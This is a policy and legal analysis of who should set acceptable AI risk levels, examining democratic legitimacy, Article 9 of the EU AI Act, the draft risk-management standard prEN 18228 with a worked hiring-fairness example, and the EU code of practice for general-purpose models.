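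The case so far rests on the firm's superior knowledge, which is a good reason to let it choose how to reduce a risk but a much weaker reason to let it choose how much risk other people must bear. Even a regulator that knew every error rate the hiring company knows would still have to decide whether those rates were acceptable, and the company's engineers have no special expertise in how much unfairness the public should tolerate.

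Coglianese and Crum do not try to fill this gap. They want regulators to ask whether a firm's objectives match the regulator's, and whether a social media algorithm balances several values in line with social welfare. These questions are sensible, but a regulator can answer them only after someone has decided what the public objectives are.

The practical advantages of flexible regulation can make the political problem worse. Moss (2025), in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, observes that experts want digital regulators to move quickly, adapt their rules and cooperate with industry. Each of these practices can take decisions further from what elected politicians approved and bring regulators closer to the companies they oversee. Moss writes mainly about public regulators, who at least answer to a legislature, and the problem is harder when the company itself makes the decision.

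### The danger of state-imposed values

Defenders also make an argument about legitimacy. A government with the power to decide an AI model's values could use that power to promote its own ideology. People increasingly ask these systems about history, politics and morality, so control over the answers would give a ruling party influence over what citizens read and think. Moss notes that liberal democracies have long kept media regulators independent of politicians for much the same reason.

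China is the clearest example of a state choosing the values itself. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A company that disagrees with these values cannot lawfully offer the public a model built on different ones.

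The US executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is far narrower. It requires federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favour. The order covers only government purchases, so companies may sell different models to everyone else. But some may prefer to build one model that satisfies all their customers, and the government's preferences would then reach the public too. The order also shows how hard it is to legislate neutrality, because Americans disagree about whether diversity, equity and inclusion is an ideology or part of ordinary fairness.

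These examples support a strong presumption against letting governments dictate a chatbot's opinions, but they are much less relevant to risk limits. A rule that no age group's wrongful-rejection rate may be more than a fifth higher than another's reflects one side of a dispute about fairness, as most equality law does, but it does not require anyone to hold that view. Democracies set similarly contested limits on air pollution and working hours without imposing official beliefs.

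Gabriel's worry about domination also applies to anyone who can impose values on others, including a company whose model answers questions for hundreds of millions of people. An open-ended process rule does not necessarily stop politicians from influencing a model's values either. An official who can withdraw a product because its risk is not "acceptable" may be able to press the developer informally about political content. A court could more easily restrain that official if the statute set a definite limit.

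### From fair procedures to company discretion

According to this defence, lawmakers should require procedures of AI developers because a divided society needs fair procedures. But "procedure" has a different meaning in each claim. For Waldron, it means a way for people who disagree to reach a common decision, such as an election followed by a vote in parliament. In a risk-management law, it means the steps a company takes to reach its own decision. Disagreement about values is a reason to give citizens an equal say, but a company can complete every step of the risk-management cycle without giving them any say.

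Julia Black's two-part article *Proceduralising regulation* (2000 and 2001) examines the popular idea of solving regulatory problems by designing procedures for participation. It distinguishes a "thin" version, based on a liberal model of democracy, from a "thick" version based on deliberation. Roughly, people in a thin procedure bring the interests they already have and look for a fair compromise, while people in a thick one exchange reasons and may change their minds. Black develops the thick version from the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who ties the validity of a norm to whether everyone concerned could accept it in free and equal discussion. In a thin procedure, applicants could bargain with the hiring company over its error rates, and in a thick one they could debate fairness with it. If the company runs its assessment alone, applicants do neither, so the process doesn't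 meet Black's description of even the thin version.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, the early social contract theorists concluded that private judgment could not be the basis for legitimate power over people whose judgments differ. A developer's view of acceptable risk is a private judgment, even if the developer reaches it carefully.

Defenders can answer that companies do not need to decide for everyone. Rawls did not apply public reason to what he called the background culture, which includes civil society associations such as churches and universities. These may follow their own doctrines within the law without being expected to justify their values to the whole public. If AI developers are like these associations, models with different values are a healthy expression of pluralism.

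This is a good argument about everyday values, such as whether chatbots should tell crude jokes, because society has little need for a common answer on them. But in other cases, people are subject to a company's values without having chosen them. Job applicants have not joined the hiring company or accepted its principles, and they can avoid its software only by giving up the job. The potential victims of a biological attack also cannot opt out of a developer's decision about how much help its model gives to strangers.

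### Markets, publicity and later laws

One reply defenders give to the charge that a few companies would be deciding for everyone is that competition keeps any single set of values from prevailing. American law relied on a similar idea for social media. Moss recounts that a 1996 statute gave platforms broad immunity for what users posted while leaving them free to moderate it, in the hope that they would respond to their users' expectations. A few companies came to dominate the market, and advertising gave them a reason to tolerate harmful content that kept people engaged. AI developers earn much of their money in other ways, so they may not repeat the pattern. But Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026), sees the same concentration of power in a handful of global technology corporations.

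The number of suppliers matters even if every product is equally accurate. Suppose a qualified person applies to three employers, each using different software that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three reject this person is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. If all three employers use the same software, and it judges the same CV in the same way each time, the chance is 5%, or one in 20. The average applicant receives just as many wrongful rejections in both cases, but with a single supplier the same people receive them again and again.

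Competition also works only through customers. Chatbot users can switch products, which gives developers an incentive to respect different tastes. But employers choose hiring software, and applicants bear its mistakes. An employer with plenty of good candidates may hardly notice if the software wrongly rejects a few. Markets also give more weight to customers with more money, whereas Waldron's principle of an equal say gives each citizen the same weight.

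Publicity does more for people who are not customers. If a company has to publish and defend its acceptance criteria, journalists, rivals and voters can criticize them. The company would find it awkward to tell older applicants that it accepted a higher error rate for them to protect its profit margin. It would have to look for reasons those applicants might accept, which is close to what Rawls asks of officials.

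Critics can fairly reply that explaining a decision to people is different from letting them influence it. Moss argues that the public must be able to test the justifications it receives and help shape them. Social media companies set up safety and advisory councils in response to criticism, but many people had no way to take part, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the councils had any power. The bodies that write technical standards for the EU AI Act have a similar problem with participation. Unver adds that their discussions tend to focus more on feasibility and market needs than on justice.

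The defenders' best reply is that a legislature can change the law later. Parliament may not know enough today to set a sensible limit for every kind of AI. It can begin with process rules, learn from the choices companies make, and set limits once it understands what is at stake. Gabriel gives another reason to keep the law open to revision. People in the past accepted serious injustices that later generations condemned, so it would be unwise to tie AI too closely to present-day morality.

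This reply holds only if legislatures receive useful information and remain free to act on it. If Gill-Pedro is right that the AI Act prevents national parliaments from demanding more of providers, the EU now has much of the power to revise. Delay also makes revision harder, because companies build products and businesses around the thresholds they have chosen and will resist changing them. And a later law comes too late for people whom the earlier choice harmed.

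### What a legitimate procedure would need

According to Gabriel, a good process for choosing AI principles should give no party an arbitrary advantage, produce detailed guidance, last over time, leave few gaps, and include everyone willing to cooperate. A company judging its own product struggles to be fair between parties because it profits from some of the answers. Combining Gabriel's list with the arguments of Rawls, Waldron and Moss, and with Bamberger's demands that delegated regulation be accountable, gives five conditions for a risk-management law.

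1. An elected legislature names the harms and rights that companies must consider, and sets limits where basic rights are at stake.
2. People exposed to the risk can take part before the company sets its criteria, whether or not they are customers, and the company has to answer their objections.
3. The company publishes its criteria in enough detail for outsiders to check them, and gives reasons that people who do not share its interests could accept.
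4. An independent body can see the evidence and overrule the company.
5. The legislature regularly learns what companies have decided, and can replace their decisions with its own.

Participation is likely to be the hardest condition to meet. In the other half of *Proceduralising regulation*, Black warns that bringing people together may not be enough, because they may argue in different ways and accept different kinds of claim as valid. An engineer might describe wrongful rejections as a false-negative rate, while an applicant might describe months of applying for jobs without speaking to a human. Someone may have to translate between them and help settle the dispute, and Black leaves open whether regulators can or should do this. Rejected applicants also have no obvious organisation to represent them.

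The conditions need not be equally strict for every decision. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whom Moss cites, treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. A developer needs little more than honest disclosure and customers who can leave to choose a chatbot's sense of humour, but it needs far stronger authority to decide how much risk to impose on strangers. Gabriel reports a similar proposal for AI systems, in which people could delegate the rules for minor goals but would have to endorse the system's fundamental principles more directly.

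For hiring software, a parliament could set the largest permissible gap between age groups. After hearing from applicants as well as employers, a regulator could approve the way the company measures that gap. This would preserve most of the flexibility Coglianese and Crum want, because the company would still choose how to stay within the limit, including which data to use, how to train the model and when a person should review its results.

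## What the EU AI Act and its draft risk standard decide and leave open

The EU AI Act does not set a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups of job applicants. The acceptable level of risk could instead come from technical standards bodies, the provider, or the authorities and courts that may later review the provider's decision.

### The wording of Article 9

Article 9(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024 and reproduced in the online AI Act Explorer, sets two tests. Residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development.

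Engineers can answer much of the feasibility question, but nobody can apply that test quite literally. The imaginary hiring company could eliminate the risk of wrongly rejecting anyone by letting every applicant through, which is technically easy but would make the software useless. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to assume a minimum level of usefulness that the safeguards must preserve, and Article 9 does not set one.

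The acceptability test requires that risk is "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges, whether the national authority, the people exposed to the risk, or anyone else. Because another article makes providers responsible for meeting these requirements, the provider judges first.

Other paragraphs also leave value judgments open. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but the Act leaves it to others to set those thresholds. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but the Act doesn't specify how much extra weight to give such harm.

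The third paragraph of Article 9 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. For example, if ranking software led applicants everywhere to write their CVs for a machine, no design choice by one company would prevent this, so the company could argue that the harm falls outside its assessment.

### How "as far as possible" disappeared

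The Commission's 2021 proposal had a stricter-sounding test, which would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino based much of their case against this test on EU medical device law, which had used the same phrase for years.

The EU's medical devices regulation defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as reducing it without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. The AI proposal borrowed the phrase but left out the definition. The Commission had already read the phrase narrowly in 2010, when it objected to an international standard for medical devices that treated it as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a firm take cost into account. A later version of the standard ruled out economic considerations in Europe.

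The bodies that certify devices then said they were unsure when a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to put any economic analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers were evidently still weighing cost against safety and now had a reason to hide it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the AI Act to use a test of reasonableness instead. Courts that decide negligence cases consider how likely and how severe the harm was, how burdensome precautions would be, and how far they would reduce the value of the activity. A 5 km/h speed limit would reduce accidents, for example, but it would also make driving much less useful. They wanted providers to resolve doubts in favour of caution rather than give burden and harm equal weight. One way to write this into law would be to excuse providers only from measures whose burden was grossly disproportionate to the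 risk.

They conceded that reasonable people could still disagree about the weights, and that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainty cheaply. They therefore also asked for "civic legitimacy", meaning that regulators with political authority should guide judgments of acceptable risk and the people affected should have a real say in them.

The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 went some way towards both demands. The final text kept less.

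| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce risk by design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Test for the remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved "when relevant" | Not mentioned |
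| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against the measures | Not mentioned |

Article 9 still uses "reasonably" to limit the risks a provider must look for, but the word no longer qualifies the judgment about the risks that remain. The negotiators dropped Parliament's version, which brought outsiders into that judgment, and adopted one that doesn't. Their reason isn't clear from the wording alone, but it is hard to see the gap as an oversight.

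### What the legislature did decide

The Act still settles a good deal. It bans some practices outright and lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A company that sells hiring software must therefore run a risk-management process, while one that recommends films generally need not. Because Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, the company selling hiring software cannot leave discrimination out of its assessment, even if its customers don't care about it.

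But fundamental rights are a broad category. In the explanation accompanying its 2021 proposal, the Commission mentioned dignity, privacy, freedom of expression and assembly, fair trial, the rights of workers and children, the integration of people with disabilities, and environmental protection, among others. Michael Veale, of University College London, went through that proposal article by article in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* and listed choices that someone would have to make before a provider could comply.

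Many of these choices concern what counts as a risk. A provider has to decide whether to consider harm to groups as well as individuals, and if so, which groups. It could count only lost jobs and loans, or also count stereotyping people or failing to understand their dialect. It might consult the people affected or rely on its own staff. Veale also asks whether a provider should consider how a system changes the organisation that uses it, as when employees start working towards whatever the software measures.

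Other choices are hidden in the data. A developer who uses school grades to represent achievement, or recorded crimes to represent crime, has made an assumption that may be wrong. The hiring company makes a similar assumption if it trains its software on past promotions as a record of who was good at the job. If managers promoted their friends, the software will learn to rate people like those friends highly. Someone has to decide how much evidence such an assumption needs and when it is too weak to use.

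The articles on human oversight and accuracy raise similar questions. If the software is 80% confident that an applicant is unsuitable, should the recruiter see a red warning? If two explanations of a ranking are equally plausible, which should the recruiter see? The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a developer can measure performance on average or separately for each group, and in a laboratory or in a real workplace. Veale argues that standards bodies make a value choice if they answer these questions, and hardly produce a standard if they leave the answers to providers.

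### The draft standard on risk management

The Commission expected standards to supply much of this detail. Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that "the real rule-making" would arguably occur in standardisation. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, the first of which was risk management.

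A provider that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal must still comply with the Act, but it has much less to prove. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the provider can point to a shared method whose adequacy others have already evaluated, instead of defending its own approach in detail. Using the standard is legally voluntary, but few companies will want the expense and uncertainty of doing without it.

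The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, appeared in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Its scope statement says that providers must "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability", but that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels", which Article 9 also leaves open. Article 9 doesn't say who judges whether residual risks are acceptable, and the draft's introduction gives that decision to the provider.

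Clause 4.4 covers the acceptability criteria. According to the draft's table of contents, it contains general requirements, a process for setting and updating the criteria for residual risk, and a process for setting the criteria for overall residual risk. A separate clause requires a management policy for establishing the criteria. The provider's managers therefore still choose the number that defines acceptable risk, though they have to follow a procedure to do so, which is better than having none.

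Annex C deals with fundamental rights. Its headings cover differences in how rights are protected and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. Annex D deals with the objective evidence behind the criteria. These annexes address the hardest value choices, but both are "informative", which in a standard means that they offer guidance and impose no requirements.

The draft makes some value choices of its own. It counts damage to property, critical infrastructure or the environment only when that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so environmental damage that harms nobody would not count. It also defines risk, as the Act does, by the probability and severity of harm, and leaves out who benefits from the system and who bears its risks.

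CEN-CENELEC tells providers to consider the "state of the art" when deciding whether a system is suitable for the market, and defines this as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned about this concept. It is unclear whether standards are meant to follow the state of the art or define it, and where good practice is uncertain, smaller developers may copy the largest ones. In January 2023 Google indicated that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. If large companies' habits define good practice, a commercial decision like that could change what everyone else treats as acceptable.

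In May 2026 CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to CEN's national members for comment, a stage called the enquiry. The draft carried a warning that it was not yet a European Standard and could change without notice. After an enquiry, the standards bodies have to address the comments and approve a final text. The Commission then has that text assessed against the Act before deciding whether to cite it.

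The standards bodies have more time to do this because the EU postponed Article 9. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and from August 2028 for regulated products. No provider has yet had to defend a judgment of acceptable risk under Article 9, so any account of how providers, authorities and courts will apply it is a forecast.

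### Who writes the standard

The draft comes from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, more than any other technical committee in the two organisations. They include academics, civil society representatives and people from industry, many of them from the largest technology companies. Two German experts convene the project that produced prEN 18228, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*.

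Experts join through their country's standards body. Anyone can apply, but membership costs money, which an expert's employer normally pays (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*). Technology companies can afford membership more easily than the people their systems affect.

EU law tries to correct the imbalance. It recognises certain organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests, gives them a right to join European committees, and funds them. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national standards bodies may take decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission had worried that some multinationals had acquired too many votes, particularly in ETSI, the telecommunications standards organisation. Civil society groups still complain that the work on AI lacks transparency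 and that large technology companies have taken it over.

These protections are weaker at the international level. European standards bodies often adopt or adapt texts from their global counterparts, ISO and IEC, and about 20 AI standards in the ISO-IEC programme overlap with the European work. Some ISO and IEC committees have refused to admit the organisations that EU law recognises. Part of a European standard may therefore come from a committee that European trade unions could not join.

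The Commission has more influence over the standards than its formal role suggests. Its officials cannot vote, and once the standards bodies accept a request, it formally has no say over the content. But Hennessy and Mügge include a quote describing the Commission as involved "much more than usual" because fundamental rights are at stake. In a small number of off-the-record interviews, standards experts told them that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, or write its own "common specifications" if a standard does too little for fundamental rights.

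So a public body could set limits on acceptable risk without a new law. But the Commission is less accountable than a parliament, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard, according to Gornet and Maxwell. They add that the Commission lacks the staff to examine each standard thoroughly.

European standards bodies usually charge people to read their standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose four harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations, partly because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. It is unclear whether the Commission must publish all such standards or only release them on request.

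### One hiring decision under Article 9

Suppose an employer uses software to fill 280 interview places from 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Group A has 250 qualified applicants and group B has 100. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the software can tell perfectly who is qualified. It still has to turn away at least 70 of the 350 qualified applicants.

The company could select the same share of qualified people from each group. With 80%, it would choose

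0.8 × 250 = 200 from group A and 0.8 × 100 = 80 from group B

which fills all 280 places. But 40% of group A would get an interview and only 16% of group B.

Alternatively, the company could select the same share of applicants from each group, 28%, or 140 people per group. Group B has only 100 qualified applicants, so 40 of its places would go to unqualified people, and 110 qualified people in group A would be rejected.

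The company could even equalise both measures. It would select 140 qualified people from group A and 56 from group B, which is 56% of the qualified applicants in each group, and give group B's remaining 84 places to unqualified applicants.

| | Equal share of qualified people | Equal share of all applicants | Both equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Selected from group B | 80 | 140 | 140 |
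| Unqualified people selected | 0 | 40 | 84 |
| Qualified people rejected | 70 | 110 | 154 |

Article 9 does not specify which of these plans to use. Suppose the company's acceptance criterion is that the share of qualified people selected may differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. The first plan passes with no gap, and the second fails with a gap of 44 points. If the company instead applies the same limit to the share of all applicants selected, the second plan passes and the first fails with a gap of 24 points. The company could set either criterion in advance, test its software against it and document the result. Anyone with the figures can check either criterion, so both are objective in the ordinary sense, and the draft standard's requirement for objective criteria does not obviously rule out either.

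Taking the feasibility test literally would make matters worse. Both gaps are risks of unequal treatment, and eliminating both is technically feasible, so the company would end up with the third plan. That plan rejects the largest number of qualified people, including 44 in the group that the second plan was meant to help. To avoid this result, the company has to decide that some gaps are worth tolerating.

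The Act's rules on data do not settle the question either, since the three hiring plans could all use the same carefully checked data. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias, but *Standardised bias?* notes that much of the technical detail is left to standards. Standards bodies must also keep within the Act. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that if the Act requires tests for discrimination in a system's input data but not in its results, a standard may not be able to add tests of the results.

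If the groups differ by a protected characteristic such as sex, EU equality law adds a ban on direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of that characteristic. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The second and third plans reject qualified people in favour of unqualified ones because of their group, which looks like direct discrimination. EU law allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but probably not this much. The first plan gives group B far fewer interviews, so its members could claim indirect discrimination. The employer would reply that it needs qualified staff, and the outcome would depend on whether its definition of "qualified" was necessary for the job. A requirement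 of ten years' unbroken employment, for instance, might exclude many women who had taken time off to raise children.

Equality law therefore probably rules out two of the plans and seriously tests the remaining one. But the case would usually be against the employer that made the decision, and the provider would still have no figure to aim for.

### Reading "acceptable" as a cost-benefit test

Some legal scholars would define "acceptable" in economic terms, so that a provider should keep adding safeguards as long as the next one reduces expected harm by more than it costs, and may then stop. They argue that the legislature allowed this reading when it removed "as far as possible", and that a stricter rule would conflict with the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation. Under one 2026 proposal, the provider would apply this cost-benefit test and then weigh the remaining risk against the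 usefulness of the whole system, so a medical tool could carry more risk than software that decides on staff bonuses.

This reading would give providers a stopping point, which Article 9 otherwise lacks. But it has some textual difficulties, because the negotiators rejected Parliament's explicit references to reasonableness and benefits, and the Act's risk classes don't depend on how useful a system is.

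The greater difficulty is that a cost-benefit test needs a value for each harm. Suppose that human review of rejected applications would cost the hiring company €30,000 a year and prevent 20 wrongful rejections. The break-even value is

€30,000 ÷ 20 = €1,500

so the review is worth its cost only if preventing one wrongful rejection is worth more than €1,500. An economist can estimate the applicant's lost earnings, but not how much it matters that the rejection was unfair. Somebody still has to choose the price. The 2026 proposal accepts that numbers are not enough and would have the provider's management make the remaining value judgments and document its reasons.

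The same proposal would limit what authorities and courts may review afterwards. Once an event has happened, people tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was and to judge decisions by their results. An authority investigating a serious accident may therefore conclude too readily that the provider was careless. Company law addresses a similar problem through the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess directors who acted in good faith and on sufficient information. The proposal would apply the same test to AI providers. A provider that searched for whichever metric made its product look best would not be acting in good faith.

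The worry about hindsight is well founded, but the analogy to company directors is weak. Directors take risks on behalf of the company and its shareholders, who can usually replace them or sell their shares. An AI provider imposes risks on strangers who can do neither. If authorities deferred to the provider's view of how much risk those strangers should bear, the provider would make the value choice and also have nearly the final say on it, which is what critics of the Act fear. A reviewer can guard against hindsight without deferring to the provider, by considering only what the provider could have known at the time and then deciding for itself whether the known risk was acceptable.

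### Should a standard answer value questions at all?

*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes three ways standards bodies could handle questions such as how much bias is acceptable. They could answer the questions themselves, follow any existing consensus, or require providers to disclose enough information for others to answer them.

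If standards bodies gave their own answers, they would need much broader participation to have any claim to legitimacy. They would also struggle to agree. The Commission's 52-member expert group on AI ethics worked for nine months and could not agree on any uses of AI that should be off limits.

Standards bodies have usually preferred to follow consensus. Laux and colleagues examined how this works in several ISO documents. ISO originally considered letting companies be certified against ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility. An advisory group warned that ISO lacked the authority to set social obligations, and ISO issued the document as guidance only. Its drafters also disagreed about whether precaution should depend on cost, and some governments feared that the wording might affect their obligations under international law.

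ISO has been similarly cautious in its work on AI. In its technical report on bias, it describes ways to measure unfairness but declines to define fairness. Its management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires each organisation to define its own data quality requirements. Laux and colleagues concluded in 2024 that European standards would probably leave the hard questions open too, and that companies would then answer them while appearing to meet an agreed norm. The scope of prEN 18228 closely fits that prediction.

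How serious this is depends on what the presumption of compliance would cover. If following the prescribed process were enough, a provider could choose a lax criterion and still be presumed compliant, as Laux and colleagues fear. Other lawyers think the presumption cannot extend to a threshold the standard does not contain, which would leave authorities free to challenge the provider's choice. The draft has an annex on how it relates to the Act's requirements, and the annex's final wording may matter more to providers than anything in clause 4.4.

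Gornet and Maxwell defend leaving thresholds out of standards. They argue that a threshold for unfairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and that a company that met it could call its system "fair enough" and stop trying to improve it. They want standards to define the available measures and how to calculate them, so that different products can be compared. But in facial recognition, for example, an average error rate across groups can make a system that fails one group badly look as good as one that works adequately for everyone. Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges to decide which measure matters and what score is good enough. On their view, prEN 18228 rightly leaves the level open, but the provider should not be the only one to set it.

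Laux and colleagues recommend "ethical disclosure by default", which aims to take the decision away from the provider. Standards would set a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports for every provider. Depending on the standard, the organisations that use a system, the people it affects, civil society groups, lawyers and regulators could request the results. They would then decide what was acceptable in their own setting, much as a hospital's ethics committee decides about treatment there.

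Disclosure would help most where the people who receive the information have both the power and a reason to act on it. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool if the figures show poor results for some of its patients. An employer can likewise refuse to buy hiring software, but it may be content with the first plan, or with a much worse one, as long as it fills its vacancies. Rejected applicants have good reason to object but no power over the purchase, so they would mainly use the figures as evidence. Knowing the selection rates for each group, they could bring a discrimination claim that they would otherwise have no reason to think they had, and a court would decide whether the difference was justified.

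## What the EU code of practice for general-purpose models decides and leaves open

Article 9 does not apply yet, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. It does not limit how much risk may remain. The Code could have set a limit, but it leaves that decision to the companies that sign its safety chapter.

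Signing the Code is voluntary, though the Code is the default way to show compliance, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code also affects companies that don't sign, because the Commission draws on it when assessing their alternative methods of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can still find that a signatory has broken the law, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

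### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office picked independent experts to chair the drafting. It looked for people with relevant expertise and no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 responses to one on the second. They also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament, and held workshops for the companies that would have to comply.

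This process was more open than the one behind the draft standard on risk management, and anyone could read the drafts for free. But voters did not elect the chairs, and Parliament did not vote on the text.

### From the framework to the release decision

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the procedure in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. A signatory first writes a safety framework, which it must approve internally at least two weeks before it places the model on the EU market. The framework contains the company's acceptance criteria, the safeguards it would add at each level of risk, and a forecast of when its models will reach the next level. It also states whether any outsider, such as a government, influences the decision to go ahead, and the company may answer that none does.

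Next, the company identifies the model's systemic risks. It must include four specified risks and search for others. For each risk, it develops scenarios of how the harm could occur, then gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

A company that tests carelessly will find little risk, so the Code has fairly demanding rules on testing. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. They need enough time, about 20 business days for most risks, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

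Independent outsiders must test the model too, unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was already on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it. Its risks count as acceptable unless the company has reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

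The company then compares its findings with its acceptance criteria. The risks must be acceptable before the company may develop the model further, use it internally or release it. If they are not, it has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Safeguards include filtering what goes into and comes out of the model, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access first. Companies must also protect the model from theft, and the Code is unusually exact about how much protection it requires. Their security must at least aim to stop outside attackers who don't work for a state and are roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The drafters themselves thus made a value choice about how much protection is enough, but they set no numbers for acceptable risk.

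Finally, the company reports to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include random samples from its tests so that the Office can interpret the results itself. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. If a model contributes to a death, the company must report it within ten days of learning of the model's involvement.

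The public receives much less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code lists community consultations and interviews with lay people as possible ways to learn about a model's effects, but it does not give participants a say in the acceptance criteria.

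### Who sets the acceptance criteria

Under Commitment 4, each signatory writes its own test for acceptable risk. Measure 4.1 provides that signatories "will describe and justify" how they determine whether risks are acceptable. The glossary defines acceptance criteria as those in the framework that "Signatories use to decide" this. The Code itself does not define "acceptable," so the only definition is the company's.

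The code does limit the company's choices, however. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define risk tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, so a tier defined as "dangerously good at biology" would not pass. The company must explain how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or someone gets round its safeguards.

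These requirements make the company's choice visible to the AI Office and harder to change quietly, but they have less effect on how strict it is. A company could define a measurable tier, justify it at length, add a margin and still tolerate a risk that most people would reject.

The code requires a company's risk tiers to include at least one that the model has not yet reached, but the company need not call that tier unacceptable. Read literally, this requirement allows a company whose model reaches the top tier to add a higher one and carry on, as long as it can justify treating the risk as acceptable.

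### How the drafts handled the level of risk

Earlier drafts came closer to setting a common limit. The first, which the European Commission published in November 2024, required companies to identify a level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards. The drafters asked readers what the levels should be and whether a consensus was forming.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) went further. It would have had companies define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible and follow any AI Office guidance on the unacceptable level of risk. The AI Office, a public body, could then have set that level for every signatory.

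The drafters removed the common scale in March 2025. They explained in the European Commission's third draft that it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. At that stage, one company could define its tiers by what a model could do and another by the harm it expected, so a common scale would have been awkward. But the final text requires every signatory to base its tiers for the compulsory risks on capabilities. This removed much of the reason for dropping the scale, yet the drafters did not restore it.

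| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier each company must define | "Intolerable" without safeguards | "Unacceptable" | "Unacceptable", for the compulsory risks | One the model has not reached |
| Common scale | Open question | Where possible | Removed | None |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory if illegal | On a list of optional risks | Part of the search for other risks |

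The third draft offered two examples of unacceptable risk tiers. In one, a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. The drafters added that they did not endorse the content of either example, and the final text contains neither.

The AI Office could still issue guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable. The final text no longer mentions such guidance, but a recital requires companies to interpret the whole chapter in line with any guidance the Office issues on the Act.

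### The four compulsory risks

The Code takes some value choices away from companies by naming four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

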